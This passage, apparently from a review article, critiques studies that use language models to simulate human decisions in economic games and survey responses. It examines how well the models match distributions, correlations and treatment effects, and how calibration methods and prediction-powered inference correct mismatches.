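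Asking Llama 3.3 70B to explain its reasoning before deciding mostly changed its average decisions and had little effect on their spread. One experiment compared orders paid for with the seller's own money and with the customer's. The reasoning prompt raised the average order from 9.2 to 10.0 units with the seller's money and from 7.9 to 9.5 with the customer's. Both averages moved closer to people's, but the difference between them, which the experiment was designed to measure, fell from 1.26 to 0.45.

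The distances compare decisions within each treatment condition, but they don't separate those decisions by the private information each player had. In one supply-chain experiment, a manufacturer knows a private demand forecast and sends a message about it to a supplier, who then chooses capacity. Zhang and colleagues compared the models' distribution of messages with people's, and did the same separately for capacities. A simulated manufacturer that sent the right mix of messages regardless of the forecast would match people's message distribution perfectly. The hypothesis test would detect this error because it checks whether messages rise with forecasts. Ten of the 11 models passed both of that experiment's tests, so their messages did rise with the forecast.

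### Inferring quality from a queue

No model in that study fully replicated the queueing experiment, in which four people decide in turn whether to buy a product. The product is worth either $3.50 or nothing, with equal probability. A buyer pays $1 for each week of waiting, and the wait is one week plus one for each earlier buyer. In one condition, nobody knows the product's value. In the other, each person has a 50% chance of knowing it, so the others can learn about the value from the length of the queue. If nobody has bought yet, informed people may have rejected the product, while a long queue suggests that they chose to buy it.

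When informed buyers may be present, uninformed people buy less often at the shortest wait, and longer waits deter them less. Zhang and colleagues found that models tended to show only one of these two effects. At a three-week wait, Qwen 32B's uninformed buyers bought 1% of the time without informed buyers and 51% with them, but at a one-week wait they nearly always bought in both conditions. GPT-4's purchase rate at one week fell from 100% to 12% when informed buyers might be present, but it rarely bought at longer waits in either condition.

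Kong, Jin and Zhang (2026) tried to fix this with longer prompts in *Improving Behavioral Alignment in LLM Social Simulations via Context Formation and Navigation*. They used regression coefficients, estimated only for uninformed buyers, to compare GPT-4o with people. The effect on short waits should be negative, and the change in the effect of waiting should be positive.

| | Effect of informed buyers at the shortest wait | Change in the effect of waiting |
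|---|---|---|
| People, original experiment | −1.14 | 0.85 |
| People, South Carolina | −0.84 | 0.22 |
| People, Michigan | −1.09 | 0.69 |
| GPT-4o, original instructions | 0.59 | −0.97 |
| GPT-4o, also told about both conditions | −0.77 | cannot be estimated |
| GPT-4o, also told how to reason | −0.42 | 1.60 |

Kong and colleagues report that the last prompt replicates the experiment, because both coefficients are significant and have the right sign. But the effect at short waits is at most half the size of the human one, and the change in the effect of waiting is about twice the largest human estimate. If, for example, 84% of people buy at the shortest wait when nobody is informed, a coefficient of −1.14 would reduce that to 44%, while −0.42 would reduce it only to 72%.

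The coefficients measure differences between the two information conditions, so they could match the human ones even if the model bought too often in both conditions. With the second prompt, GPT-4o did not match people in either condition. It never bought at waits longer than a week, while some people did.

The successful prompt also supplies part of the answer by instructing the model to consider what "the observable cue suggests" and to update its belief, which is the mechanism the experiment was designed to detect. Kong and colleagues acknowledge that researchers can't write such a prompt when the mechanism is still in question. They argue that GPT-4o was not simply recalling the published result, because the original instructions alone failed. But the longer prompts also contain the original study's labels for its two conditions, which could make recall easier.

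In a second experiment by Kong and colleagues, only inventors know whether their invention is good, and they may offer investors a bonus if it fails to attract enough funding. Among people, good inventions with a bonus were funded more often when inventors chose whether to offer it than when the experimenter assigned bonuses at random. GPT-4o reproduced this result after being prompted to apply Bayes' rule.

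The test statistics, 3.10 for people and 2.45 for GPT-4o, can't be compared directly because they depend on the number of groups. The human experiment had eight groups in one condition and six in the other, and 3.10 is the highest value the test can give with so few. It means that every group with chosen bonuses had a higher funding rate than every group with random ones. Kong and colleagues simulated 40 groups per condition. If they also compared groups, 2.45 means that a simulated group with chosen bonuses had the higher funding rate in only about two thirds of the pairs. The test also doesn't measure how often inventors with good and bad inventions offer a bonus, which is the distribution that depends on private information.

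### Bargaining, persuasion and repeated games

In *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) compared base models with their post-trained versions. They used 120 pairs of open-weight models and 10,050 decisions that people made while playing against language models. The games were of four kinds:

- **Bargaining** (1,788 decisions). Two players take turns proposing how to divide money that loses value over time, and the person accepts or rejects each offer.
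- **Negotiation** (1,182 decisions). A seller and a buyer, each with a private value for an item, take turns naming a price. The person can accept, reject or trade with someone else at no profit.
- **Persuasion** (3,180 decisions). A seller, who in some versions knows the quality of a product, recommends it to a buyer over 20 rounds. The person decides whether to buy.
- **Repeated matrix games** (3,900 decisions). The person chooses between two moves for ten rounds, in the prisoner's dilemma or a coordination game.

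For each decision, the researchers gave the model the rules, the person's role and everything that had happened so far. They read the model's probabilities for the possible answers and correlated the probability of accepting, buying or cooperating with what people did. They dropped comparisons between two models if either put too little probability on valid answers or if both predicted poorly, which left 235 of the 480 possible comparisons.

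The base model won 213 of these, nearly ten times as many as the post-trained model. The ratio was 25 to 1 in negotiation, the game with private values. Base models still won about five times as often when both versions received the same prompt format, so the chat format does not explain the result. The p-value below 10⁻⁴⁰ overstates the certainty because it treats the comparisons as independent. The comparisons reuse the same human decisions, and 97 of the comparisons involve Qwen models. However, base models won most comparisons in each of the seven largest model families.

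Post-trained models did better than base models in simpler tasks. They won 57 of 71 comparisons on matrix games that people played once, and 62 of 90 on choices between two lotteries. They also won more of the comparisons on the first round of bargaining, negotiation and persuasion, but base models won 169 of 182 from the second round on.

Shapira and colleagues conclude that post-training moves predictions towards how people ought to behave. This helps in one-shot games, where human choices correlate at 0.62 with the game-theoretic solution, and hurts once people start to retaliate or reward each other. A simpler explanation is that base models are good at continuing patterns and predict that a player will repeat earlier choices. That could account for some of their advantage in persuasion and matrix games. It doesn't explain their advantage in bargaining and negotiation, where accepting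 an offer ends the game. A player's earlier responses were therefore all refusals, and repeating them would never predict an acceptance.

This result complements SimBench's finding that post-training helps on questions where people agree and hurts where they are divided, but it uses a different kind of measure. Correlation measures whether a model gives higher probabilities to the offers that people accept more often, not whether those probabilities match people's acceptance rates. For example, if people accept generous offers 80% of the time and stingy ones 20% of the time, a model that predicts 80% and 20% has the same correlation with people's decisions as one that predicts 51% and 49% or one that predicts 99% and 1%. So base models better track how decisions depend on the situation, but their conditional distributions may still be far from people's.

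### The right spread for the wrong reasons

Saponara and colleagues used the centipede game, in which two players take turns choosing to take or pass. The player who takes gets 75% of the pot, and the other player gets the rest. If nobody takes in six turns, the players get nothing in one version and split the pot equally in the other. The human data came from 164 people in the first version and 162 in the second.

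Without a social-preference profile, most of the eight models were nearly deterministic. Saponara and colleagues then ran the models with each of 56 profiles from the human sample and averaged the results, weighting each profile by how common it was. The average error in the chance of taking at each turn fell from 0.32 to 0.24 in the version of the game that ends with nothing, and from 0.46 to 0.28 in the other version. A player who took with a probability of 50% at every turn would still have been closer to people than six of the eight models in the first version and three in the second.

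Averaging over the profiles hides how decisions depend on them and can also distort predictions about whole games. If half of the players always take and half always pass, the average chance of passing is 50% at every turn. Multiplying these averages over six turns, as the paper's formula for outcomes does, gives a 1.6% chance of reaching the end. The actual chance would be 25%, because two players who always pass would meet in a quarter of games.

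Varying the model's settings and the prompt's wording, without adding human profiles, can also bring the spread of answers closer to people's. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) tested Qwen 2.5 models under 360 combinations of size, temperature, numerical precision, training stage and wording. Pooling answers from different combinations raised the relative spread from 0.109 to 0.179, compared with 0.200 for people.

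The Qwen models did not reproduce the varied reasoning behind the spread of human answers. In one of Teo's two games, each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and the player closest to two thirds of the average wins. Someone who expects others to average 50 picks 33, and someone who expects them to average 33 picks 22. People's guesses spread over several such levels and average about 37. Each Qwen model concentrated on one or two numbers. The largest model picked 44.44 almost every time, which is two thirds of two thirds of 100.

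The other game ran for ten rounds. Players in groups of four decided how much of 20 tokens to put into a shared fund, which returned 0.4 tokens to each member for every token contributed. People started at about half and contributed 0.91 tokens less each round. The models' contributions rose slightly on average at every model size, and their distribution in each round was far from the human one.

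Teo also told the models what the others contributed on average and asked for a response, which tests a conditional relationship. For each extra token in that average, the largest model added between 0.47 and 0.70 tokens, close to the human range of 0.5 to 0.7. Teo infers that the model can respond as people do but does not update during the game. This slope alone doesn't establish that. If each member of a group contributes 0.6 times the others' average, contributions drift towards zero, but if each adds 4 tokens to that amount, they settle at 10. A model can therefore match the human slope without its contributions ever declining, if the fixed amount it adds is too large.

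### What a replicated effect is good for

None of these comparisons with people measures the full distance between conditional distributions for each piece of private information.

| Study | What the comparison holds fixed | What it compares with people |
|---|---|---|
| Shah and colleagues | Auction format | Size, direction and order of average errors |
| Feng and colleagues | Number of bidders, or the person imitated | Average reserve prices, or each person's distribution of prices |
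| Zhang and colleagues | Treatment condition | Effects, and the distribution of each decision variable |
| Kong and colleagues | Waiting time and information condition | Sign and significance of effects |
| Shapira and colleagues | Each player's role and history | Correlation with individual decisions |
| Saponara and colleagues | Turn in the game | Average chance of taking |
| Teo | Round, or others' contributions | Distribution of contributions, or slope of the response |

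Shapira and colleagues come closest to testing p(a | t, c), because their models are given the information each player had. Scoring the same predictions with log-loss would test the conditional distributions themselves. Shah and colleagues show that the models' bids depend on private values, but not that this dependence matches the one in people's bids. The remaining studies mostly test averages or distributions within a condition.

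A match in treatment effects is enough for some purposes. Someone with ten ideas for an auction and money to test two needs only a rough ranking. Shah and colleagues recommend using models to produce such rankings, then running a human experiment to measure the size of the effect. Their GPT-4o experiments cost less than $400, compared with about $15,000 for a similar human study. They also advise checking first that the model reproduces known human orderings, which is important because the models tested by Zhang and colleagues often failed.

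A simulation can match a treatment's effect on decisions but get its effect on outcomes wrong when outcomes depend on the spread of decisions. Suppose every shop has demand for 10 units. Half of human managers order 5 and half order 15, while a model always orders 10. A new payment scheme raises every order by one unit, both among people and in the simulation, so the model matches the treatment effect on orders exactly. Average sales among people rise from 7.5 to 8, because the managers who ordered too little now sell one more unit. Simulated sales stay at 10, because the model's orders already met demand.

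## Checking how answers go together

Survey researchers often want to know which views people tend to hold together. A simulation can match the percentages for every question and still reverse how the answers go together. For example, if people who want lower taxes are more likely than others to want stricter immigration rules, the simulation could make them less likely to.

| | Yes to both | Only lower taxes | Only stricter rules | No to both | Correlation |
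|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40% | 10% | 10% | 40% | +0.6 |
| Model | 10% | 40% | 40% | 10% | −0.6 |

Half of the real people and half of the simulated people say yes to each question, so the total variation distance is zero for both questions. For the four combinations of answers, it is 0.6. If a party campaigned on both policies, 40% of real voters would agree with its whole programme, but only 10% of simulated voters would.

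### Where correlations come from

Two answers can be correlated because different kinds of people answer both questions differently, or because people with the same profile still differ in ways that affect both answers. If x is the profile in the prompt and m₁(x) and m₂(x) are the average answers of people with that profile, the covariance splits into two parts:

Cov(y₁, y₂) = Cov(m₁(x), m₂(x)) + E[Cov(y₁, y₂ | x)]

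The first term is the between-profile part and the second is the within-profile part. If a researcher asks each question in a separate call and draws each answer independently, the within-profile part is zero, so the simulated answers can be correlated only through the profile.

### Correlations between group averages

*Beyond Marginal Distributions* tests a between-group version of this. It compares two ways of making Phi-3-mini, a small open model, answer like ten groups of people: men, women, two age groups, liberals, conservatives, Germans, US Americans, Latin Americans and people from the Middle East. The first is persona prompting, and the second is OpinionGPT, which adds weights trained separately for each group on posts from Reddit forums such as AskAGerman.

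The researchers drew 500 answers per group to each of 193 World Values Survey questions. Judged one question at a time, the fine-tuned model's answers were closer to the human answers than those from persona prompting, with an average distance of 0.198 compared with 0.219. Fine-tuning also improved more on the unprompted model than persona prompting did in eight of the ten groups.

They then compared correlations in four steps:

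1. They dropped the 18 questions whose answers have no order, which left 175.
2. They calculated each group's average answer to each question on a scale from 0 to 1.
3. For every pair of questions, they correlated the two sets of ten group averages. This gives 15,225 correlations for people and as many for each simulation.
4. They compared the human and simulated lists in two ways. The correlation between the lists shows whether the same pairs of questions go together, and the root mean square error shows how far apart the values are.

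| | Correlation between lists | Root mean square error |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model | 0.090 | 0.638 |
| Persona prompting | 0.158 | 0.679 |
| Human averages shuffled among groups | −0.004 | 0.849 |
| Two halves of the human sample | 0.999 | 0.006 |

Persona prompting matched the pattern of the correlations slightly better and their size slightly worse. When the researchers merged the questions into 12 topics, persona prompting's correlation with the human list rose to 0.240, while the fine-tuned model's fell to −0.018. They suggest this is because the ten separately trained sets of weights drifted apart, whereas all the personas come from one model, but they did not test this.

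Neither method is much better than assuming that no two questions are related. Shuffling ten values at random produces correlations with a variance of 1/9, so the human correlations must have a root mean square of about √(0.849² − 1/9) = 0.78. A simulation in which every correlation was zero would therefore have an error of 0.78. The narrow intervals around the two models' scores (0.08 to 0.10 and 0.15 to 0.17) cover only the randomness in the models' replies, not the choice of groups. With only ten groups, one unusual group can shift thousands of correlations at once.

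Correlations between group averages can also be very different from correlations between individuals. Suppose that in half of all groups 40% of people say yes to each of two questions, and in the other half 60% do. The group averages are then perfectly correlated. If individuals within each group answer the two questions independently, the correlation across individuals is only 0.04. If as few people as possible in each group say yes to both, it is −0.6. The study could not check individual correlations because no simulated person answered more than one question. It proposes having the model fill in whole questionnaires, with its earlier answers in the prompt.

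### Whole questionnaires from one simulated person

In *Probable but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) tested 47 language models this way. They gave each model the profiles of 100 Lithuanian employees, each listing 11 facts such as age, education and position, and asked for answers to all 68 questions of a workplace survey in one reply. They scored the match on single questions as 1 minus the average Jensen-Shannon divergence between the model's answers and those of all 263 employees surveyed. They compared the human and simulated lists of correlations as in step 4, but calculated the correlations across individuals.

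| | Single questions | Correlations |
|---|---|---|
| Independent draws from the human percentages | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.69 | 0.45 |
| Median of the 47 models | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| MiniMax M2.7, the best model on correlations | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Gaussian copula | 0.98 | 0.81 |
| Real answers of the same 100 people | 1.00 | 0.92 |

The first row is the extreme case of matching each question separately. The copula is a statistical model that doesn't process language. It records how often people gave each answer and how strongly the answers correlated, then generates artificial respondents whose answers follow the same patterns. When fitted to the other 163 employees' answers, it did as well as the best language model on correlations and much better on single questions. A researcher with that many completed questionnaires would gain little from using a language model on this survey.

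A sample of 100 people is too small to rank the best models against real people. With only the 100 profiled employees as the reference, a second sample of 100 real employees scored 0.73 on correlations and the best language models scored 0.78.

In the same experiment, the researchers also tested 14 "decision models", which return separate probabilities for each question instead of text and so leave out the within-profile part. Of the 47 language models, 33 reproduced the correlations better than any decision model. Drawing one answer at random from each set of probabilities raised every decision model's score on single questions to between 0.83 and 0.96, but it lowered every model's score on correlations, by more than half for seven of them. Profiles alone explain little of the human pattern here. A regression that predicted each answer from the profile scored 0.03 on correlations when its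 answers were drawn at random.

In *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions*, Huang, Li and Shao (2026) found the same trade-off in training. They fine-tuned an open model on a survey of teachers and tested it on countries left out of the training. When they trained it on one question at a time, its divergence from the human answers was 0.012 for single questions and 0.150 for combinations of related answers. When they trained it with the teacher's earlier answers in the prompt, the divergence was 0.015 for single questions and 0.034 for combinations.

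### Correlations that are too strong

If a model doubled every human correlation, its correlations would still correlate perfectly with the human ones, so comparing the pattern does not reveal whether they are all too large. Bang and colleagues, whose simulated Americans followed party lines too closely, also measured the size of the correlations. Answers on unrelated issues, such as climate policy and veterans' health care, were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated among simulated people as among real ones. GPT-6.1 Sol had the highest ratio. The ratio between two human samples was at most 1.08.

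Making the answers more random reduces these correlations, but for the wrong reason. If each answer combines a stable opinion with independent noise, then

observed correlation = correlation of stable opinions × √(R₁R₂)

where R₁ and R₂ are the reliabilities of the two questions, meaning the correlation between a person's answers when asked the same question twice. A model whose correlations are twice too strong will match people if its reliability is cut in half. Bang and colleagues found roughly this with Qwen3.8. Higher temperatures, backstories and instructions to avoid stereotypes brought the correlations closer to the human ones, but reliability was only 33–59% of the human level. Researchers should therefore report reliability next to any correlation score.

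### Choices between profiles

In a conjoint experiment, people choose between profiles, such as two immigrants or two candidates, whose attributes vary at random. *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences* used five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, to repeat 13 experimental set-ups from six published studies. Each simulated participant had the demographics of a real one and saw the same profiles.

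All five models passed both tests of single attributes in all 13 set-ups, but these tests are very easy. They compare how often each attribute value appears in the chosen profiles, which depends mostly on how often the experimenter showed it. If half of the candidates have experience and people choose those candidates 55% of the time, a model with the opposite preference would choose them 45% of the time. The Hellinger distance between these distributions, which can range from 0 to 1, is 0.07, well within the study's limit of 0.3. The other test correlates the model's shares with people's across all attribute values. An attribute with two values has shares near 50% and one with ten values has shares near 10%, so this correlation will be high even for a model that chooses at random.

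The results for whole profiles were mixed. In the studies of climate agreements, immigration and housing, the combinations of attributes that the models chose differed detectably from those that people chose. In the study of climate migration, no model's combinations differed detectably from people's, and in two studies of political candidates, whether a difference was detected depended on the model and the temperature. Failure to detect a difference is weak evidence of a match, because there are so many possible profiles that most appear rarely.

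No model passed the individual test, which required a score of 0.7 for predicting each participant's choices. That threshold does not account for how often people would repeat their own choices, so it is unclear how much of the shortfall is due to the models.

### Relations with people's other characteristics

*Beyond the Mean* distinguishes three kinds of match, which it calls structural, marginal and individual fidelity. Its data come from a South Korean survey in May 2020, in which 1,466 people rated the accuracy of 18 true and 18 false claims about COVID-19. A person's discernment is their average rating of the true claims minus their average rating of the false ones.

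For structural fidelity, the researchers correlated discernment with 12 characteristics, including age, political orientation and trust in intuition, first among people and then in the simulation. They compared the two sets of correlations, a and b, with Lin's concordance coefficient:

2 Cov(a, b) / (Var(a) + Var(b) + (ā − b̄)²)

This measure equals 1 only if every simulated value equals the human one, so it is lower when the simulated correlations are uniformly too strong. Regression coefficients were compared in the same way. Marginal fidelity is the Wasserstein distance between the human and simulated distributions of discernment. Individual fidelity is mainly the correlation between people's discernment and that of their simulated copies.

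The researchers compared prompts with and without five example respondents, and had the prompts ask for all 36 ratings together or one at a time. They also fine-tuned two versions of an open model, Qwen3-8B, on 74 respondents. One version wrote its ratings as text, and the other used a small added classifier to choose among the possible ratings. They tested every method on the remaining 1,392 people.

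| Method | Structural, correlations | Structural, regression | Marginal distance (lower is better) | Individual correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples, all together | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.12 |
| No examples, one at a time | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.48 | 0.31 |
| Five examples, all together | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| Five examples, one at a time | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.41 | 0.27 |
| Fine-tuned, text | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.63 | 0.17 |
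| Fine-tuned, classifier | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.17 | 0.37 |

Giving five examples and asking for everything together produced the second-best distribution but the worst structural score for correlations. The fine-tuned classifier did best on most measures, but its structural advantage over asking one question at a time without examples is uncertain because their intervals overlap (0.76 to 0.89 and 0.71 to 0.85). Even its individual correlation of 0.37 accounts for only 14% of the variance in discernment between people.

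Asking one question at a time did no harm here because the prompt included all 12 characteristics. How those characteristics relate to discernment depends only on differences between profiles, which separate questions preserve. The test doesn't measure whether, among people with the same profile, those who believe one false claim are more likely to believe another.

The classifier's structural score for correlations was 0.86 among independents, 0.73 among liberals and, as mentioned earlier, 0.40 among conservatives, with a very wide interval. For regression coefficients, the study reports only the overall score of 0.78. Noise probably explains part of the lower score among conservatives. If the true correlations had a standard deviation of 0.10, a perfect simulator with one simulated copy per person would score about 0.93 on 1,392 people but only 0.68 on the 215 conservatives.

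### Which test for which purpose

A correct marginal distribution is enough for a poll total, provided that the simulated sample is weighted like the population. Wrong correlations between questions do not affect the percentages for any single question.

A **segmentation** sorts people into types by their combinations of answers, so it depends on the joint distribution. Matching every pairwise correlation does not guarantee that the joint distribution matches. Suppose a quarter of people say yes to all three of a survey's questions, a quarter only to the first, a quarter only to the second and a quarter only to the third. Every pair of questions is uncorrelated, as it would be if everyone answered at random, but only four of the eight possible combinations occur. The researcher should compare the shares of whole combinations or, if there are too many, train a classifier to distinguish human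 questionnaires from simulated ones. *Plausible but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026), an earlier audit of 37 models, found that a simple classifier could almost always tell them apart. Given one questionnaire of each kind, it would typically pick out the simulated one 99% of the time.

For a **regression**, the sign and size of the coefficients have to match, in the same population and with the same variables. In the conjoint experiments, the models often got the direction of an attribute's effect right, but their typical error frequently exceeded 5 percentage points, about the median effect in such experiments. The earlier Lithuanian audit tested regressions more directly by fitting a model of work performance to simulated employees and using it to predict the performance of real ones. The average R² was −0.14, compared with 0.28 for a regression fitted to real employees. A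 negative R² means the predictions were worse than predicting the average for everyone. Wrong averages can also lower R², so the coefficients need a separate check. A good score on correlations between questions doesn't show that a regression will match. In the later audit, GPT-6 Luna matched those correlations better when it wrote its answers as text than when it returned separate probabilities (0.57 versus 0.34), but the regression fitted to its text answers made worse predictions for real employees (R² of −0.26 versus 0.18).

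In a **simulated conversation**, each reply has to fit what the same person has already said and heard. Tests on a single completed questionnaire don't cover this. One check is to ask the same questions again later. In the survey that Bang and colleagues used, people moved to the other side of the scale in 8.1% of cases after ten days. With the usual persona methods, Qwen3.8's simulated people did so in 15–18% of cases, while most of Gemma 4's personas changed sides less often than people. Another check is to measure how much a message changes opinions. News-style messages about an issue shifted people's views on spending by an average of 0.10 standard deviations. The same messages shifted simulated people's views by 0.64 with Qwen and 0.45 with Gemma, so a campaign that tested its messages on simulated people would greatly overestimate the messages' effect.

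## Correcting a mismatch with human data

Researchers who find a mismatch can use human answers to change the model so that its distributions move closer to people's. They can instead use answers from a sample of people to correct the estimates they calculate from the model's answers. Correcting the estimates provides statistical guarantees that changing the model usually does not.

### Changing the temperature

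Raising the temperature can correct an overconfident model. If the model splits 90–10 and people split 60–40, a temperature of ln(0.9/0.1)/ln(0.6/0.4), or about 5.4, makes the two match.

Temperature scales all the gaps between the options' log-probabilities by the same positive factor, so the model's most probable option stays the most probable at every temperature. If people split 40–60 between two options and the model favours the less popular one, temperature can at best produce an even split, which is still off by 10 percentage points. Temperature also can't separate two options to which the model assigns equal probability, no matter how much more often people choose one of them.

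*Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (Jo, 2026) measured how much temperature scaling helps on OpinionQA, using the 1-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2, a very small model. The model's average Wasserstein distance from the survey respondents was 0.22 without correction, 0.17 with the single temperature that worked best on the training questions, and 0.11 with the best temperature for each question. Choosing the best temperature for each question requires the human answers that the model is supposed to predict, so it shows the limit of temperature scaling but is not a usable method.

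### Training on whole distributions

Fine-tuning can also change the order of the options. Jo used the share of respondents who chose each answer, p(k), as the training target and minimised the cross-entropy, −Σ p(k) ln q(k). This is the same penalty as in pretraining, with survey shares in place of the frequencies in text. To see why it is lowest when the model's distribution q equals p, subtract the penalty that a perfect model would receive:

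−Σ p(k) ln q(k) + Σ p(k) ln p(k) = −Σ p(k) ln(q(k)/p(k))

≥ −Σ p(k) (q(k)/p(k) − 1) = Σ p(k) − Σ q(k) = 0

The inequality holds because ln z is never greater than z − 1. The two are equal only at z = 1, so any q that differs from p has a higher penalty than p itself. If 70% of people say yes, the penalty is 0.611 for a model that answers yes 70% of the time, 0.693 at 50%, and 0.765 at 90%. If the model is trained only on the most common answer, as Tan and colleagues did for groups in Singapore, the penalty is lowest when it answers yes 100% of the time.

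After fine-tuning on 70% of the questions, Llama had an average distance of 0.13 on questions it had not seen. This is better than using a single temperature for all questions but worse than the 0.11 from a separate temperature per question, so Jo's description of it as beating temperature scaling is only partly right. The single temperature achieved 0.05 of the 0.09 improvement, so much of the benefit of fine-tuning may come from making an overconfident model less confident rather than from teaching it what people think.

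The same doubt applies to the tests across topics. Jo trained the model on one of eight topics at a time and tested it on the others, and the distance fell in all but one combination. Some of the largest gains came from training on COVID-19 or politics and testing on trust in institutions. Jo infers that transfer depends on how closely the topics are related. But a model that has only learned to spread its answers more would also improve on every topic. Comparing the results with temperature scaling on each topic could distinguish between the two explanations.

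The mismatch was harder to correct on open-ended questions. Jo also used questions from the game show *Family Feud*, such as "name something people read", each with answers from 100 people. Training on a tenth of the questions lowered the total variation distance on unseen ones by only 0.07, to 0.67. For 20% of the unseen questions, none of the model's 100 answers matched any human answer, down from about 30% before training.

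Both kinds of training had side effects. After training on opinions, the model did worse on almost all of the 15 subjects Jo reports from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. After training on *Family Feud*, it did better on MMLU but broke off about a third of its short stories early and told jokes without punchlines. A larger model might lose less, but tuning a model to simulate people may make it worse at other tasks.

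### Which cases were new

Jo's main test shows that a correction can carry over to new questions for the same population, the US public as a whole. Other researchers have tried to correct conditional distributions, and the value of their results depends on which cases they kept out of training.

*Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* keeps the model unchanged and fits a regression from the model's percentages to the human ones. If a model tends to give 60% to answers that only 25% of people choose, the regression maps 60% to 25%. The researchers then rescale the corrected percentages to add up to 100%. They used 92 questions from three surveys and tested the regressions on new questions, but for groups that were already in the training data. On a scale where 100 is a perfect match, the score rose in 94.8% of settings, by 16.3 points on average. Often, one to ten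 examples were enough.

In some cases the regression's output probably didn't depend on the model's answers. For high-income respondents to the World Values Survey, Claude 3.5, Llama 3.2 90B and Mistral Large scored 77.1, 66.0 and 74.3 before calibration, and all three scored exactly 82.2 afterwards. They also tied after calibration at 80.2 for middle-income respondents and 82.4 for low-income respondents. Such a regression predicts the same share for every option, which is a uniform guess once the shares are rescaled. That would explain the ties and why so few examples were needed.

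The regression also does not account for which group a percentage describes, so it corrects a prediction of 60% the same way for every group. Calibration raised the average score across five models from 69.7 to 81.1 for Central Africa but lowered it from 85.6 to 82.6 for Australia and New Zealand. The prompts in this comparison didn't name the region, so each model's predictions were the same for all regions both before and after calibration. The correction helped regions that were far from the models' default answers and hurt some that were close to them.

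Huang, Li and Shao (2026), in *Distribution Shift Alignment Helps LLMs Simulate Survey Response Distributions*, fine-tune a model to fit both the distribution of answers given a respondent's background and the way that distribution shifts from one background to another. This can in principle bring the model closer to the truth than its own training data, because the percentages for a small group are noisy, while a pattern shared by many groups is less so. On five public survey datasets, the method reduced the amount of real data needed by 53–69%, though it still needs real respondents to learn from.

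In *Distributional Alignment for Large Language Models under Domain Shift*, Pham, Qu and colleagues (2026) predict how people in a given country would answer a question, and test their method inside and outside the domain used for training. The method retrieves related World Values Survey questions and their answer distributions, estimates which broad values each answer option expresses, and predicts the percentage of people choosing each option. It lowered the Jensen-Shannon divergence by up to 44% on average compared with strong alternatives. Small divergences are roughly proportional to the square of the gap between predicted and actual percentages, so a 44% reduction means the gap shrank by roughly a quarter. The method would have much less relevant data for a subject unrelated to anything in the survey.

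For BehaviorBench, Huang and colleagues fine-tuned two open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.3 70B, on 649,394 examples of game moves, personality tests and research papers. The test used data from people who were not in the training data, but most of the games and all the personality questions appeared in both. The researchers kept one game, a version of the prisoner's dilemma, out of training. Averaged over the benchmark's tasks, fine-tuning improved distributional scores by 46–63% but individual predictions by only 4.0–12.3%.

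Huang and colleagues suggest this is because the distributional scores only require p(y | c), the spread of behaviour in a situation, while individual predictions require p(y | x, c), which also depends on the person. A model can get much closer to the pooled distribution by varying its choices more, without learning who makes which choice. Fine-tuning may therefore fix the marginal distribution but leave most of the error in the conditional distributions.

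A distribution can also be conditioned on the type of interaction instead of the kind of person. *PolyAlign* (Sai Teja, Khan and colleagues, 2026) sorts English and Chinese texts by language, number of turns, kind of response and length, then trains small models so that each type of interaction counts equally. On new prompts of types seen in training, this gave a better overall score for usefulness and human-like style than ordinary fine-tuning in seven of eight combinations of model and language.

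A further training stage in *PolyAlign* favours responses whose linguistic features fall between the 10th and 90th percentiles of human responses of that type. A model that always wrote a typical response would fully meet this criterion, so the stage does not reward human variety. In all eight combinations, models trained this way scored lower than those from the equal-weight stage on a measure of similarity between whole collections of text.

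None of these studies tests whether a correction learned from people with certain private information carries over to people with different private information. A researcher could test this by training a model on bidders who value an item little and evaluating it on bidders who value it highly.

### Correcting the estimate

Suppose a model simulates 10,000 people and 60% of them say yes. A researcher also asks 100 real people, chosen at random from the same population, and 45% say yes. When the model predicts the answers of those same 100 people, 58% of its predictions are yes, so it overestimates by 13 percentage points. Subtracting 13 from 60 gives a corrected estimate of 47%.

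Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, describe a more general version of this correction, called prediction-powered inference:

estimate = human average − λ × (model's average for the 100 − model's average for the 10,000)

The 100 people are a random sample, so the term in brackets is zero on average over repeated samples. The estimate is therefore right on average however wrong the model is, as long as the model was not trained on these people's answers. The researcher chooses λ, which is 1 in the calculation above, to make the estimate as precise as possible.

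If the model predicts 65 of the 100 answers correctly, the results are as follows.

| Estimate | Share saying yes | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 simulated people | 60% | 0.5 |
| 100 real people | 45% | 5.0 |
| Combined, λ = 1 | 47% | 5.8 |
| Combined, λ = 0.32 | 45.6% | 4.7 |

The simulated sample alone gives a precise but wrong answer. Combining the samples with λ = 1 removes the bias but gives a noisier estimate than the human sample alone, because the model's errors vary so much from person to person. With the best λ, the estimate is slightly more precise than the human sample alone, with all 10,000 simulated people adding about as much precision as 11 extra interviews would.

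With a very large simulated sample, the effective sample size is n/(1 − r²), where n is the number of real people and r is the correlation between their answers and the model's predictions. In the example, r is 0.32. The best method in *Beyond the Mean* reached 0.37 for individual people, which would give 100 respondents an effective sample size of 116. An effective sample size of 200 would require a correlation of 0.71. A model that matches the population's percentages exactly but assigns answers to people at random has a correlation of zero, so it doesn't increase the effective sample size.

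Gains in practice have been similarly small. Hullman and colleagues report that adding 100,000 predicted decisions to 10,000 human decisions in moral dilemmas gave an effective sample size of at most 11,275. In two large social surveys, with 100 human responses as the reference, the gain was at most 14%. They note that a researcher with enough human data to estimate the bias well may not need the simulation.

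The correction applies only to the quantity being estimated. A model that swaps two groups' answers can still have the right overall percentage, in which case correcting that percentage leaves the groups swapped. Correcting each group separately would work, but it requires a human sample from every group, and small samples give noisy corrections.

### Surrogate outcomes

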